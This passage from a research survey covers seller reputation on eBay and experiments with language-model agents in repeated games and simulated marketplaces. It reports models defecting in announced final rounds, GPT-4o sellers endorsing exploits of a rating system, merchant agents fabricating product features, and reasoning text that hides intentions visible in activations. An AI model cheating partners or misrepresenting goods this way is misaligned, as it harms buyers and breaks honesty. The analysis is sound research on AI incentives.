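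This may be the most encouraging laboratory result for ratings. It depends on players expecting another game, and the gains from cooperation in this experiment were large. It does not show how a player with an excellent record would behave in a final game whose date everyone knows.

### What a first bad mark costs an eBay seller

Laboratory participants play for a few hours or weeks and risk small sums, while online sellers can spend years building a rating and then earn a living from it. To measure the value of such a rating, Resnick and colleagues arranged for an experienced eBay seller to sell identical postcards under his own name and under an assumed one. The established name had 2,000 positive marks and one negative, while the new one had 10 positive marks. Buyers paid about 8 percent more for cards sold under the established name.

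A premium of this size can deter cheating only if the seller is patient. Suppose a new seller in the running example can charge only the production cost of 4, while an established one can charge 8 percent more, or 4.32. The extra 0.32 on each later sale outweighs the 2 saved by shipping a low-quality product if β is at least 0.86, and the 4 saved by shipping nothing if β is at least 0.93. A good rating may also bring more sales, which would lower both thresholds.

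Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers to see what happened after their first negative rating. According to a draft of the paper (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006), between October 2002 and March 2003 they collected completed auctions for two kinds of collectible coins, a laptop model and a soft toy. They then copied each seller's full rating history from eBay's site.

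These histories did not list sales, so Cabral and Hortaçsu used the number of ratings in place of the number of sales. This works if buyers are equally likely to rate any seller, and their tests found no sign that the likelihood varied with the seller's characteristics. They counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users seemed to regard them as complaints.

In the published version, a seller's sales grow by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrink by 8 percent a week afterwards. A seller with 100 sales a week would have about 163 a week after ten weeks of that growth, or about 43 after ten weeks of that decline. A seller who expected such a decline would have a strong reason to avoid the first negative rating.

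Comparing each seller with its own past avoids the problem that sellers may differ from one another in ways the data do not show. But it does not prove that buyers' reaction to the bad mark caused the whole decline. A seller who has run out of stock or fallen ill might disappoint a customer and also list fewer items.

Negative ratings after the first have much less effect on sales, and they arrive 25 percent more rapidly than the first. In their draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu explain this with a model in which a seller works hard to keep a perfect record, then makes less effort after losing it. This fits Kreps and Wilson's suggestion that a reputation gives a stronger incentive if it breaks easily, but it also shows that the incentive fades after the first accident.

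Later bad marks arrive faster than earlier ones, whereas the model by Aperjis and colleagues predicts that sellers become more careful as they approach the number of marks at which buyers leave. Differences in character between sellers could hide any extra care, and buyers may complain more readily after somebody else has done so. The faster arrival of later marks is therefore weak evidence that sellers deliberately lower their quality.

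### Bad marks before a seller leaves

Cabral and Hortaçsu also find that sellers receive more negative ratings just before they leave eBay than on average over their whole time on the site. The theory predicts this for sellers who know they are about to leave and no longer need their rating. A seller might plan this from the start, or decide to leave for another reason and then stop taking care over the last few orders.

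Bad ratings could also come before the decision to quit, since a seller who is bad at the job or unlucky may collect complaints, lose customers and give up. If honest sellers got a bad rating on 1 percent of their sales and some of them quit as soon as they got one, the last rating of each of those who quit would be negative, even though none of them had cheated or changed their behaviour.

Another of Cabral and Hortaçsu's results fits this explanation better. Sellers are more likely to leave when their reputation is lower, whereas a seller who plans to exploit a rating does best to start cheating while it is high. This does not rule out exploitation either, because cheating will already have lowered a seller's rating by the time the seller leaves.

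The number and value of a seller's last orders would help to separate these explanations. A seller exploiting a good rating would try to take more orders than usual, or more valuable ones, before leaving, while a failing seller would normally have fewer orders. The histories in the study include complaints but not the value of past orders, because eBay kept auction prices and descriptions online for only thirty days. Researchers therefore cannot use them to test whether the one-time gain had grown larger than the continuation value.

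The dates of complaints can help distinguish sellers who exploited their ratings from sellers whose businesses were failing. If a seller with a long, clean record suddenly receives dozens of complaints about orders from the same week, it has probably exploited its rating. If complaints rose for months while sales fell, the seller was more likely failing. An average over all departing sellers combines the two groups, so a few large frauds could go unnoticed among people who just stopped selling toys and coins.

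When a seller abandons an account, its rating history doesn't show whether the seller has left the market or opened another account.

Jin and Kato measured dishonesty directly instead of relying on ratings. They bought baseball cards whose sellers claimed a certain quality, then had a professional agency grade them. Sellers with better reputations were more honest, but the price differences between sellers did not fully make up for the losses buyers could expect from false claims, so buyers who relied on prices to reflect that risk paid too much.

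### When both sides rate each other

When Cabral and Hortaçsu collected their data, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other. Rating buyers is useful because they can also cheat, for example by refusing to pay or by claiming that a good product was faulty. But it also lets sellers punish honest complaints. A buyer who posts a negative rating may get one in return, and so may decide it is safer to say nothing.

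This silence weakens the seller's incentive to be honest. Suppose that, in the running example, 60 percent of cheated buyers would report if they had nothing to fear, but half of those stay silent because the seller might retaliate. The minimum β that keeps the seller honest then rises from about 0.45 to about 0.63. Sellers with a β between these values would cheat only because their buyers are afraid to complain.

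A retaliatory mark does not repair the seller's rating, so a seller who thought only about the current sale would have no reason to leave one. It can benefit the seller if future buyers see it and decide not to complain, just as the chain store fights its first rivals to deter later ones. eBay's practice of publishing every comment could help a seller build a reputation for retaliating, because anyone could see how it had answered earlier complaints.

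Fear of retaliation also makes ratings less informative. In the sample from Cabral and Hortaçsu's draft, negative marks made up less than 1 percent of the average seller's ratings. That low share partly reflects good service, but it may also reflect dissatisfied buyers who kept quiet, and a reader of the ratings cannot tell how much. A 99 percent positive rating therefore does not imply a 99 percent chance of honest delivery.

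A marketplace can prevent this kind of retaliation by hiding both ratings until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed, so that neither side can base its rating on the other's. However, this also delays warnings to other traders, which gives a seller who cheats on many orders in a short time longer to find new victims.

In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers could then complain without risking a negative rating in return, but sellers lost a way to warn each other about dishonest buyers. The marketplace has to deal with those buyers in some other way, such as investigating reports of unpaid orders.

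The effect of such a change is hard to judge from the ratings alone. If more cheated buyers dare to complain, the share of negative ratings rises even when sellers deliver exactly as before, but it falls again if sellers respond by delivering better products. The average rating could therefore stay the same even though service had improved. To measure the improvement, a marketplace would need evidence that retaliation had never affected, such as refunds or inspections like the one Jin and Kato arranged.

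Service could also be better after the change because existing sellers are making more effort now that complaints are more likely, or because the worst sellers are leaving. Comparing the same sellers before and after the change would isolate the first effect, and counting departures would help measure the second. The distinction matters for AI agents because an operator whose agent is failing can often replace the model and stay in the market, while a person who is bad at selling may have to leave.

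### From people to software agents

A program that maximises profit faces the same incentives in these experiments as a student who does. If the partner is certain to cheat in round 10, either of them earns more by cheating in round 9. How soon an AI agent acts on this depends on what it knows and what its operator has told it to do, and results from humans provide little evidence about either.

In the laboratory, people learned to cheat earlier as they gained experience with a series of partners. Some software agents keep no memory from one job to the next, so they may approach every customer like a player in a first game. Others may have logs from thousands of customers, more experience than anyone had in Mao's experiment. An agent may also have read about the prisoner's dilemma during training and know the standard solution before its first job. We cannot tell from the results of students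 with one afternoon's practice which of these agents would cooperate longest.

The share of cooperative players is even less likely to carry over to AI agents. The 40 percent who never cheated first in Mao's experiment were people with their own habits. If most agents in a market run on the same model, nearly all of them may cooperate or nearly all may cheat. A buyer would then need evidence about that model and its instructions, and an update from the developer could change how the whole market behaves at once.

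In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, teams of two who talked before agreeing on a choice cheated earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled faster. Their conversations show that they tried to cheat one round before the other team, but did not consider that the other team might be planning the same thing. An AI agent that reasons at length before acting might behave like these teams, but it might also realize that the other player could have the same plan.

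The speed of software could help honest trade. Friedman and Oprea (2012) compared eight-round games with a version in which players earned money continuously and could change their choice at any moment. Cooperation was much higher in the continuous version, because a player who cheated gained only until the partner reacted. Two agents could similarly limit the gain from cheating by exchanging data in small pieces and checking each piece before sending the next. This does not work for a job that the customer pays for in advance and can check only weeks later.

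The eBay evidence comes from sellers who bore the consequences of their own ratings. A seller who lost customers after a bad rating lost income and might have been left with unsold coins. The operator of an AI agent may run many other agents and hold no stock, so the same drop in sales may matter less to the operator.

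## Language models in repeated games with an announced end

Researchers can give language models the games that students play in the laboratory by writing the payoffs, the number of rounds and the moves so far into a prompt. In an early study, *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma but stopped cooperating for good once a partner had cheated. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with people and found that two, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people typically do.

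*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how 25 models from seven developers behaved in each round of games with a known end. The models played 38 games. Ten of these test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The prompt includes the sentence "You will play 10 rounds in total with the same player" and gives the number of the current round. Arbitrary letters stand for the two moves, so the word "cooperate" cannot influence a model's choice.

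### Three patterns

The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated, averaged over the ten cooperation games.

| Model | Games played | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
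| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 13% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in the last round of more than half their games, compared with 3 or 4 percent for the students in the study by Embrey and colleagues. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54 percent of games in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, hardly cooperated.

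A model's developer does not reliably predict its pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9.

The most profitable round to start cheating depends on the partner. Against tit-for-tat in a 10-round standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, and one who cheats only in the last round earns 32 (27 + 5). Cheating from round 9 onward earns 30, and cheating from the start earns 14. Against a partner who always cooperates, cheating from the start earns 50.

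Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour to the 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative one until near the end. The comparison is loose, because Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed programs, which have no beliefs to influence. Cheating only in the last round is the best reply to tit-for-tat, and finding that strategy takes just one step of reasoning backward from the end.

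GPT-5 Nano plays as full backward induction predicts, but a model that cheats in every game regardless of length would produce the same figures. Affonso announced the number of rounds in every game, so the results cannot distinguish backward induction from unconditional cheating.

### How many games are behind the figures

According to Affonso's notes on methods, the larger models each played 7 ten-round games and the others each played up to 20. That would make at most 500 games altogether for 25 models, but the pooled total is 7,668.

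The smaller numbers are almost certainly a mistake. A separate table of cooperation rates lists the game counts shown above, which add up to 7,668 across all 25 models. The percentages also fit these counts, since 41 of 72 is 56.9 percent, Affonso's figure for Opus 4.6 in round 10. The analysis of how models respond to a partner's last move uses 648 pairs of consecutive rounds for Opus 4.6, or nine for each of 72 games.

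With 72 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's last-round rate runs from about 45 to 68 percent. With seven games, it would run from about 25 to 84 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's zero out of 61 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. These intervals treat the games as independent repetitions, although the larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

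A more serious problem is that the average combines different kinds of games. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, but the ten games include one for which it makes no such prediction, in which players want to visit a bar only if fewer than 60 percent of the others go. Affonso's design provides 13 fixed opponents for each prisoner's dilemma and three general ones for every game. If the larger models met the 13 in the four prisoner's dilemmas and the three in the other six games, they played about 52 prisoner's dilemmas and 18 other games. In that case, even if Opus 4.6 cooperated at the end of all 18 other games, it must also have cooperated at the end of roughly 40 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas.

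The opponents also lower the average, because some of the fixed programs always cheat and others never cooperate again after being cheated once. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had cheated. If those rates held in round 10, and 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57 percent of the time. At the same rates, it would cooperate in the last round about nine times out of ten with a partner who had cooperated throughout. Affonso does not report last-round choices separately for such partners, so this is an estimate.

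### When the prompt hides the end

Frequent cooperation in the last round is surprising only if the model knows that the round is the last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier paper on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Seven models exchanged messages and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version. The earlier paper described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with an upper limit that both players knew. Backward induction from a known limit predicts constant cheating, so they compared the models' behaviour with that prediction.

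Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the transcripts and found that every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt had shown only the number of the current round, so a model in round 15 had no reason to think that the game was about to end. The models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of their valid moves throughout. This would have been strong evidence that they ignore backward induction if they had known when the game would end. Since they did not know, cooperating as long as the partner does was a sensible strategy for a selfish player, and the researchers withdrew the comparison.

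They also found that some of the apparent cheating came from a software error. Models that reason at length before answering sometimes used up their limit of 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) and returned nothing, which the program recorded as cheating. This happened in 78 percent of the moves by Kimi K2, a Moonshot model that the first paper had credited with "strategic defection timing". The empty answers also made average cooperation appear to fall to 76 percent over the course of the game, much like the decline that theory predicts before a known end.

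Affonso's study is less likely to have this error. It allowed at least 4,096 tokens per answer and excluded games without a recognisable choice (less than 1 percent of the total). The Gemini 3 models also wrote about defecting in round 10, so empty answers probably don't explain their sudden change.

### Changing the length and the chance of stopping

A model that reasons correctly about why the end matters should cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. In most available experiments, models play differently when the end is fixed than when it is open, but they respond weakly or inconsistently to the probability that the game will continue.

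Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Some games had one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so their expected lengths were the same. With the payoffs used, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the probability of another round is at least 0.54, so 0.75 is enough and 0.5 is slightly too low. The models cooperated more when future rounds were possible, as people do, but Zheng and colleagues conclude that they applied such rules more rigidly than people and reacted less to changes in the game.

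*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of arrangements that might support cooperation, found that the chance of another round did not affect how well repeating the game worked.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played tournaments in which each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after every round. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half, which was true at 10 and 25 percent but not at 75. As the chance of ending rose to 75 percent, Google's model moved towards cheating in every round, consistent with this calculation, while OpenAI's moved towards cooperating in every round.

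In one of its explanations, the Gemini model miscalculated how long a match would last. The match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so it would last 1.33 rounds on average. The model wrote that the average was four rounds and chose to cooperate because there was enough time to build trust. Four rounds is the average for a 25 percent chance of ending, where its conclusion would have made sense.

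Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied a game with an announced end in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund returns 0.4 to every player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor with less. Teo tested several sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. In ten-round games, human contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly.

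The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had an open end than when it had a fixed one. Smaller models showed no such difference. But even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the largest model cut its contribution in that round at only one of the five randomness settings, and Teo treats that result as noise. According to Teo, the model recognises a type of game and recalls a suitable level of cooperation, without working out what the current round implies.

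### Principle or oversight

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply not apply backward induction to these games. If they have only overlooked the chance to cheat safely, they may take it once a longer prompt or a clever operator makes it clear. A trading partner would have more reason to expect cooperation in a new situation from a model that recognized the chance and still delivered.

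Inability is an unlikely explanation for last-round cooperation in the newest Claude models. GPT-4.1, which is older, cheated in 67 of its 68 last rounds, and Sonnet 4.5 cooperated much less at the end, so the one step of reasoning required is not very hard. Inability is more plausible for Teo's small models. Last-round cooperation can therefore have different causes in different models, and the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

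Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and in 41 of 72 in round 10. The approaching end made no visible difference, which is consistent with a model that cooperates on principle or one that just copies its partner's last move.

The text that models write before choosing might help, and Affonso counted how often certain words occur in it. Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano, which wrote more often about what was "optimal". The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round 9, and then about strategy and defection.

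Word counts cannot show whether a model noticed the chance to cheat and rejected it or never noticed it, since it may write about fairness in either case. Gemini's change of vocabulary also partly restates its choice, because a model that has decided to defect will naturally use the word "defect". It would be more informative to count how often models cooperate in the last round even though they have written that their partner can no longer retaliate.

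Even that would rely on the text being a fair record of the model's reasons. Das, Dube and a co-author (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined the written reasoning and internal activations of a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed programs and was told only that the game would probably continue. In one round against tit-for-tat, they found signs of the idea "exploit" in the activations about 600 tokens before the word appeared in the text. Fear of exploitation or punishment sometimes showed up in the activations but not in the text.

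Some of the cheating also came from the model misidentifying its partner. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model had the wrong kind of partner in mind by the end of its reasoning. In 95 percent of those cases, it had considered the right answer and then abandoned it. It often mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always cheats, and so cheated a partner that would have returned its cooperation.

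A direct test would be to ask the model, before its last move, which choice earns more and whether the partner can respond. If it answers both questions correctly and still cooperates, it has not overlooked the opportunity to defect. Asking might change the choice, so a comparison group would have to play without the questions. Affonso's existing data could provide an easier check. The same models played centipede games, in which players take turns to continue or to stop and take the larger share, and Affonso recorded how often they stopped where backward induction implies they should. A model that stops correctly there but cooperates at the end of a prisoner's dilemma can probably do the reasoning.

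A model with a stable disposition should also behave similarly when the wording changes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game to two models in three ways without changing its payoffs. Claude Haiku bluffed in about 59 percent of the relevant rounds under every description, but GPT-4o-mini went from 8 percent to at least 65 percent when they replaced the original story with a drier description. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks and describes one for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that varies the model's assigned persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of past moves. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale.

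Instructions may matter more than wording. In Affonso's games, no operator told the model to maximise profit. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and co-workers in which models complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 percent for people. A model that cooperates without instructions may still cheat if an operator wants it to.

### What changes with a new version

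Average cooperation in Affonso's games differs greatly between model versions from the same developer. It fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini. It rose in Google's cheap Flash models, from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 29 percent in version 2.5 and 57 percent in version 3.

The defection rate rose from about 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 percent with GPT-5 Mini, so it less than doubled. Affonso incorrectly writes that a firm making that switch would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

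The larger models show no steady trend across versions. OpenAI's cooperated in 54 percent of rounds in version 4.1, 23 percent in 5.3 and 48 percent in 5.4. Google's fell from 56 percent in Gemini 3 Pro to 36 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated in 69 to 72 percent of rounds, compared with 39 to 40 percent for its small Haiku models. Part of that gap arises because the small models also played against each other and met more cheating. Haiku 4.5's response rates imply that it would have cooperated in about 51 percent of rounds after the first, instead of 37 percent, if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's did. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 68 percent of those rounds.

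An average can also stay nearly the same while last-round behaviour changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69 percent of rounds overall and Sonnet 4.6 in 71 percent, but in round 10, the last, the rate rose from 32 to 59 percent. Someone comparing their averages would miss that the older version was much more likely to cheat at the end. An operator that updates its agent's model could change this behaviour in either direction without any early sign in the agent's scores.

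### What two-player games leave out

In Affonso's games, nobody outside the pair learns what happened, and each game starts without any memory of earlier ones, so what a model does in round 10, the last round, cannot affect how later partners treat it. Gemini 3 Pro might well cooperate to the end if future partners could see its rating, but these games do not test that.

A public record does not help if the whole market has a known end. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) examines a game in which donors can give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else, and everyone can see the history of donations. The paper proves by backward induction that selfish donors never give if they all know which round is last. Experiments on ratings therefore need to end one relationship while the market continues.

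Models may also use records differently than the theory assumes. In *CoopEval*, a mechanism that let players see how a new partner had treated others produced significantly less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. The mechanism also worked better when the game was more likely to stop, although a shorter future should make a good record less valuable. If customers' agents respond to good records this way, a seller has little reason to earn one.

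The players in Affonso's games cannot choose their partners either, so a cooperative player paired with GPT-5 Nano has to stay for all ten rounds and can only retaliate. In a market, customers could leave a model that always cheats, and it would soon have none left. The people in Kamei and Putterman's experiment learned to protect their records because a good record gave them access to good partners.

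Finally, the stakes stay the same from the first round to the last. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperator in round 10 earns 2 extra points, after nine rounds that may have earned 27. A good record doesn't raise the stakes of the tenth round, whereas in Gatta and colleagues' model it increases the amount an agent can seize. One of Affonso's versions raises the reward for cheating a cooperator from 5 to 7 points, but in all ten rounds. A model's willingness to give up 2 points to cooperate is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with an order worth more than everything it had earned before. A closer test would let cooperation increase the size of later exchanges, announce the last one, and compare the choices of models that had built up different stakes.

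## Simulated markets with language-model buyers and sellers

A model that cheats in the two-player games of the previous section cannot lose customers to a rival, because it has only one partner. Several research groups have built small markets in which language models list products, and in some of these markets models also buy the products and rate the sellers.

### Ratings and warrants in the same market

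The running example takes its payoffs from one of these markets, which Lei and colleagues call TruthMarketTwin. In each run, ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, makes every decision. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

Each seller can spend 18 per round on production. As in the running example, a high-quality product costs 4 to make and a low-quality one costs 2, and a seller earns 4 by selling high quality honestly or 6 by selling low quality as high. A seller can also offer low quality openly for 3 and earn 1. The marketplace sets all prices by the advertised quality. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers can see after a delay. Later in the game, a seller can wipe its record and start again.

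In one version of the market, buyers have only these ratings to protect them. In the other, a seller can back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, called a warrant. A buyer can challenge the claim for a fee of 1 and receives the deposit if the claim was false. The table shows averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
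| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| False sales (low quality sold as high) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

False sales fell from 12.8 percent of the total to 3.0 percent. Each version was run only five times, but the drop in the number of false sales is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

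The drop in cheating explains only part of the buyers' extra gain. If an honest high-quality sale had replaced each of the 31.8 false sales that disappeared, buyers would have gained about 254 more. They actually gained 709 more, mostly because sellers produced more. With ratings alone, sellers left more than a third of their production budget unspent, even though everything they listed sold.

### What sellers said and what they did

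Lei and colleagues also interviewed every seller in every round of the ratings-only market, without storing the answers in the seller's memory. The questions covered five weaknesses from Kerr and Cohen's catalogue of ways to cheat a rating system. For each weakness, the seller chose between an answer that exploited it and one that did not.

| Weakness | Share of answers that exploit it |
|---|---|
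| The market is about to close | 100% |
| A seller with a bad record can start again | 63.4% |
| Buyers have no ratings yet in the opening rounds | 43.4% |
| Low prices can build a rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | 16.2% |

The 100 percent does not prove that every seller planned to cheat at the end. The question starts with "Imagine that THIS is the final round of the market", adds that "your reputation will be deleted", and then asks whether the seller would sell low quality "to maximize your final profit". The sellers' instructions already included "Your sole objective is to maximize your total profit", so the question practically gives them the answer. The question is also hypothetical, so saying yes in round 2 is not the same as planning to cheat in round 10.

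The wording may explain some of the differences between the questions too. In the question about the last round, the exploiting answer is to "switch to Low Quality", which does not mention lying. In the question about delayed ratings, it is "I plan to act dishonestly during this period to maximize profit before being caught", and few sellers chose it. In the question about starting again, every seller read that it had bad reviews from "past fraudulent behavior", even if it had never cheated. The question about low prices included an option that no seller could carry out, because the marketplace set the prices.

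The sellers' conduct did not match their answers. The average number of high-quality products never fell below 13, though it would have been zero in round 10 if all ten sellers had switched to low quality then. The number of low-quality products stayed between 10 and 13 from round 2 onward. When sellers explained their false listings, they wrote more about deception in rounds 8 to 10, but there was no matching jump in the product counts.

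Sellers started again about 10.6 times per run. Their instructions allowed exactly one action per round, so a seller that started again apparently gave up a round of sales to replace a rating that didn't affect its sales.

The amount of cheating is uncertain because the table that reports the interviews gives 131.6 false listings per run, or 26 percent of all listings, instead of 45.8. Lei and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the two figures may come from separate sets of runs.

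### A rating that nobody paid for

Every product sold, so a seller's rating did not affect how much business it got. This may not have been apparent to the sellers, because their instructions said that a higher rating "may attract more buyers" and their own sales were the only evidence to the contrary.

A profit-maximising seller would have made nine low-quality products in every round, called them all high quality and earned 54. The best honest plan, four high-quality products and one low-quality one, earned 17. The sellers averaged about 12 per round, less than an honest seller would have earned by spending its whole budget. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers' answers as rational exploitation, but GPT-4o was not maximising its profit in this market.

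If every seller had cheated on this scale, sales would no longer have been guaranteed, because ninety products at 8 each would have cost 720 and the ten buyers had 600 between them. At the level of cheating that occurred, the buyers never ran out of money.

In this market, GPT-4o mostly delivered what it advertised when cheating was more profitable and carried no real penalty. The market therefore cannot show whether a valuable rating keeps a model honest or tempts it to cheat.

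### How a warrant deters cheating in the last round

Let p be the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim. A false claim with a warrant earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, because each challenge costs it the deposit of 8. An honest high-quality sale earns 4, so honesty pays better when

6 − 8p < 4, which is the same as p > 1/4.

This compares one product with another, but a seller spending its whole budget compares nine false claims, which earn 54 − 72p, with the honest plan, which earns 17. If deposits do not use up the production budget, honesty earns more only when p is above about 0.51. Buyers have good reason to challenge that often. When they can challenge, they have already seen the product and know whether the claim was false, and a successful challenge earns them 7 after the fee.

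This calculation does not depend on later trade. A seller with a warrant loses its deposit in the same round it cheats, even if that round is the last, so backward induction cannot start from a final round in which cheating goes unpunished. The marketplace only has to hold the deposit until the buyer has had time to inspect the product, even if trading ends first.

Warrants also grow with the size of an order. Cheating on ten units brings an extra 20 and puts deposits of 80 at risk. The stake in Gatta and colleagues' model likewise grows with the agent's business, but it covers the whole business rather than individual orders.

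However, warrants are optional. A dishonest seller can leave one off and keep the full 6, as long as buyers still accept claims without it. In theory, buyers would learn to refuse such claims, because a warrant costs an honest seller nothing, so its absence is suspicious. But in this market, products sold with or without a warrant, so a seller that cared only about profit had no reason to stop cheating.

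The totals fit this account. Sellers earned exactly 6 and buyers lost exactly 4 on each of the 14 false sales, so the figures include no forfeited deposits. Either sellers made their false claims without warrants, buyers didn't challenge the claims, or the researchers didn't count the forfeited deposits. Lei and colleagues do not report how many products had warrants or how many buyers challenged claims.

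The fall in cheating may therefore have come from the instructions. Sellers in the warrant market read a worked example in which a false claim with a warrant ends in a loss. This example alone could steer GPT-4o towards honest listings, but it would be weaker protection than a deposit if a seller worked out that it could skip the warrant.

### Messages about financial pressure

In another experiment, Lei and colleagues posted bad news in a channel that the sellers shared, with separate messages about higher platform fees, price cuts by competitors, and a large loan payment due in seven days.

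| Message | False sales, ratings only | False sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that warrants work less well when pressure reduces profit margins. But the price-war message did not change those margins, since the marketplace still paid 8 and 3 and production still cost 4 and 2. The results also varied so much between runs that the gap between 8.0 and 1.0 false sales is less than two standard errors, so the price war may not be a special case.

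More surprisingly, sellers with only ratings made far fewer false sales after bad news than the 45.8 they made without it. This may be because they could discuss their plans in the shared channel. The paper is inconsistent about whether sellers in the original market had such a channel, so its results cannot separate the effect of the bad news from the effect of letting sellers talk.

### Penalties without proof

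A warrant works only if somebody can check whether the claim was true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace that cannot check claims and relies on customer complaints alone. Thirty merchants, each run by a language model, write listings for products from real brand catalogues over five or six rounds. Each merchant sees some of its product's true features and can add others to attract buyers. An added feature counts as a fabrication if the full catalogue record does not support it.

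Telling the merchants to be honest had little effect. The researchers tried six versions of the instruction, from a polite request to a strict ban, on four models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. When the merchants were also told to beat their competitors, between 43 and 93 percent of the features they added were made up.

The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating when it drew too many complaints. Their penalty is

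c(1 + λr) × (D − τ), or zero if D is below τ.

Here D is the share of customers who complain, r is the current rating from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ, about 7.5 percent, protects honest merchants, whose customers complain by mistake about 5 percent of the time. The term λr, with λ at about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for merchants with high ratings. If 17.5 percent of customers complain, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 0.46c, while one with a rating of 0.2 loses 0.17c.

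The extra severity addresses the stronger temptation to lie that comes with a high rating. Yang and colleagues assume that a trusted merchant reaches more buyers, so it gains more by lying, and that its customers are less likely to notice or report a false claim. They chose the strength of these effects, so their results don't show how strong the effects are in real markets.

Ratings have market value in this simulation because merchants with lower ratings sell less. That penalty alone hardly changed the models' behavior, and they kept fabricating as their ratings and sales fell. Fabrication dropped only when the researchers added a note after each fall in the rating, telling the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and that it should reverse that change. A version of the note that stayed in the merchant's memory reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage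 points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

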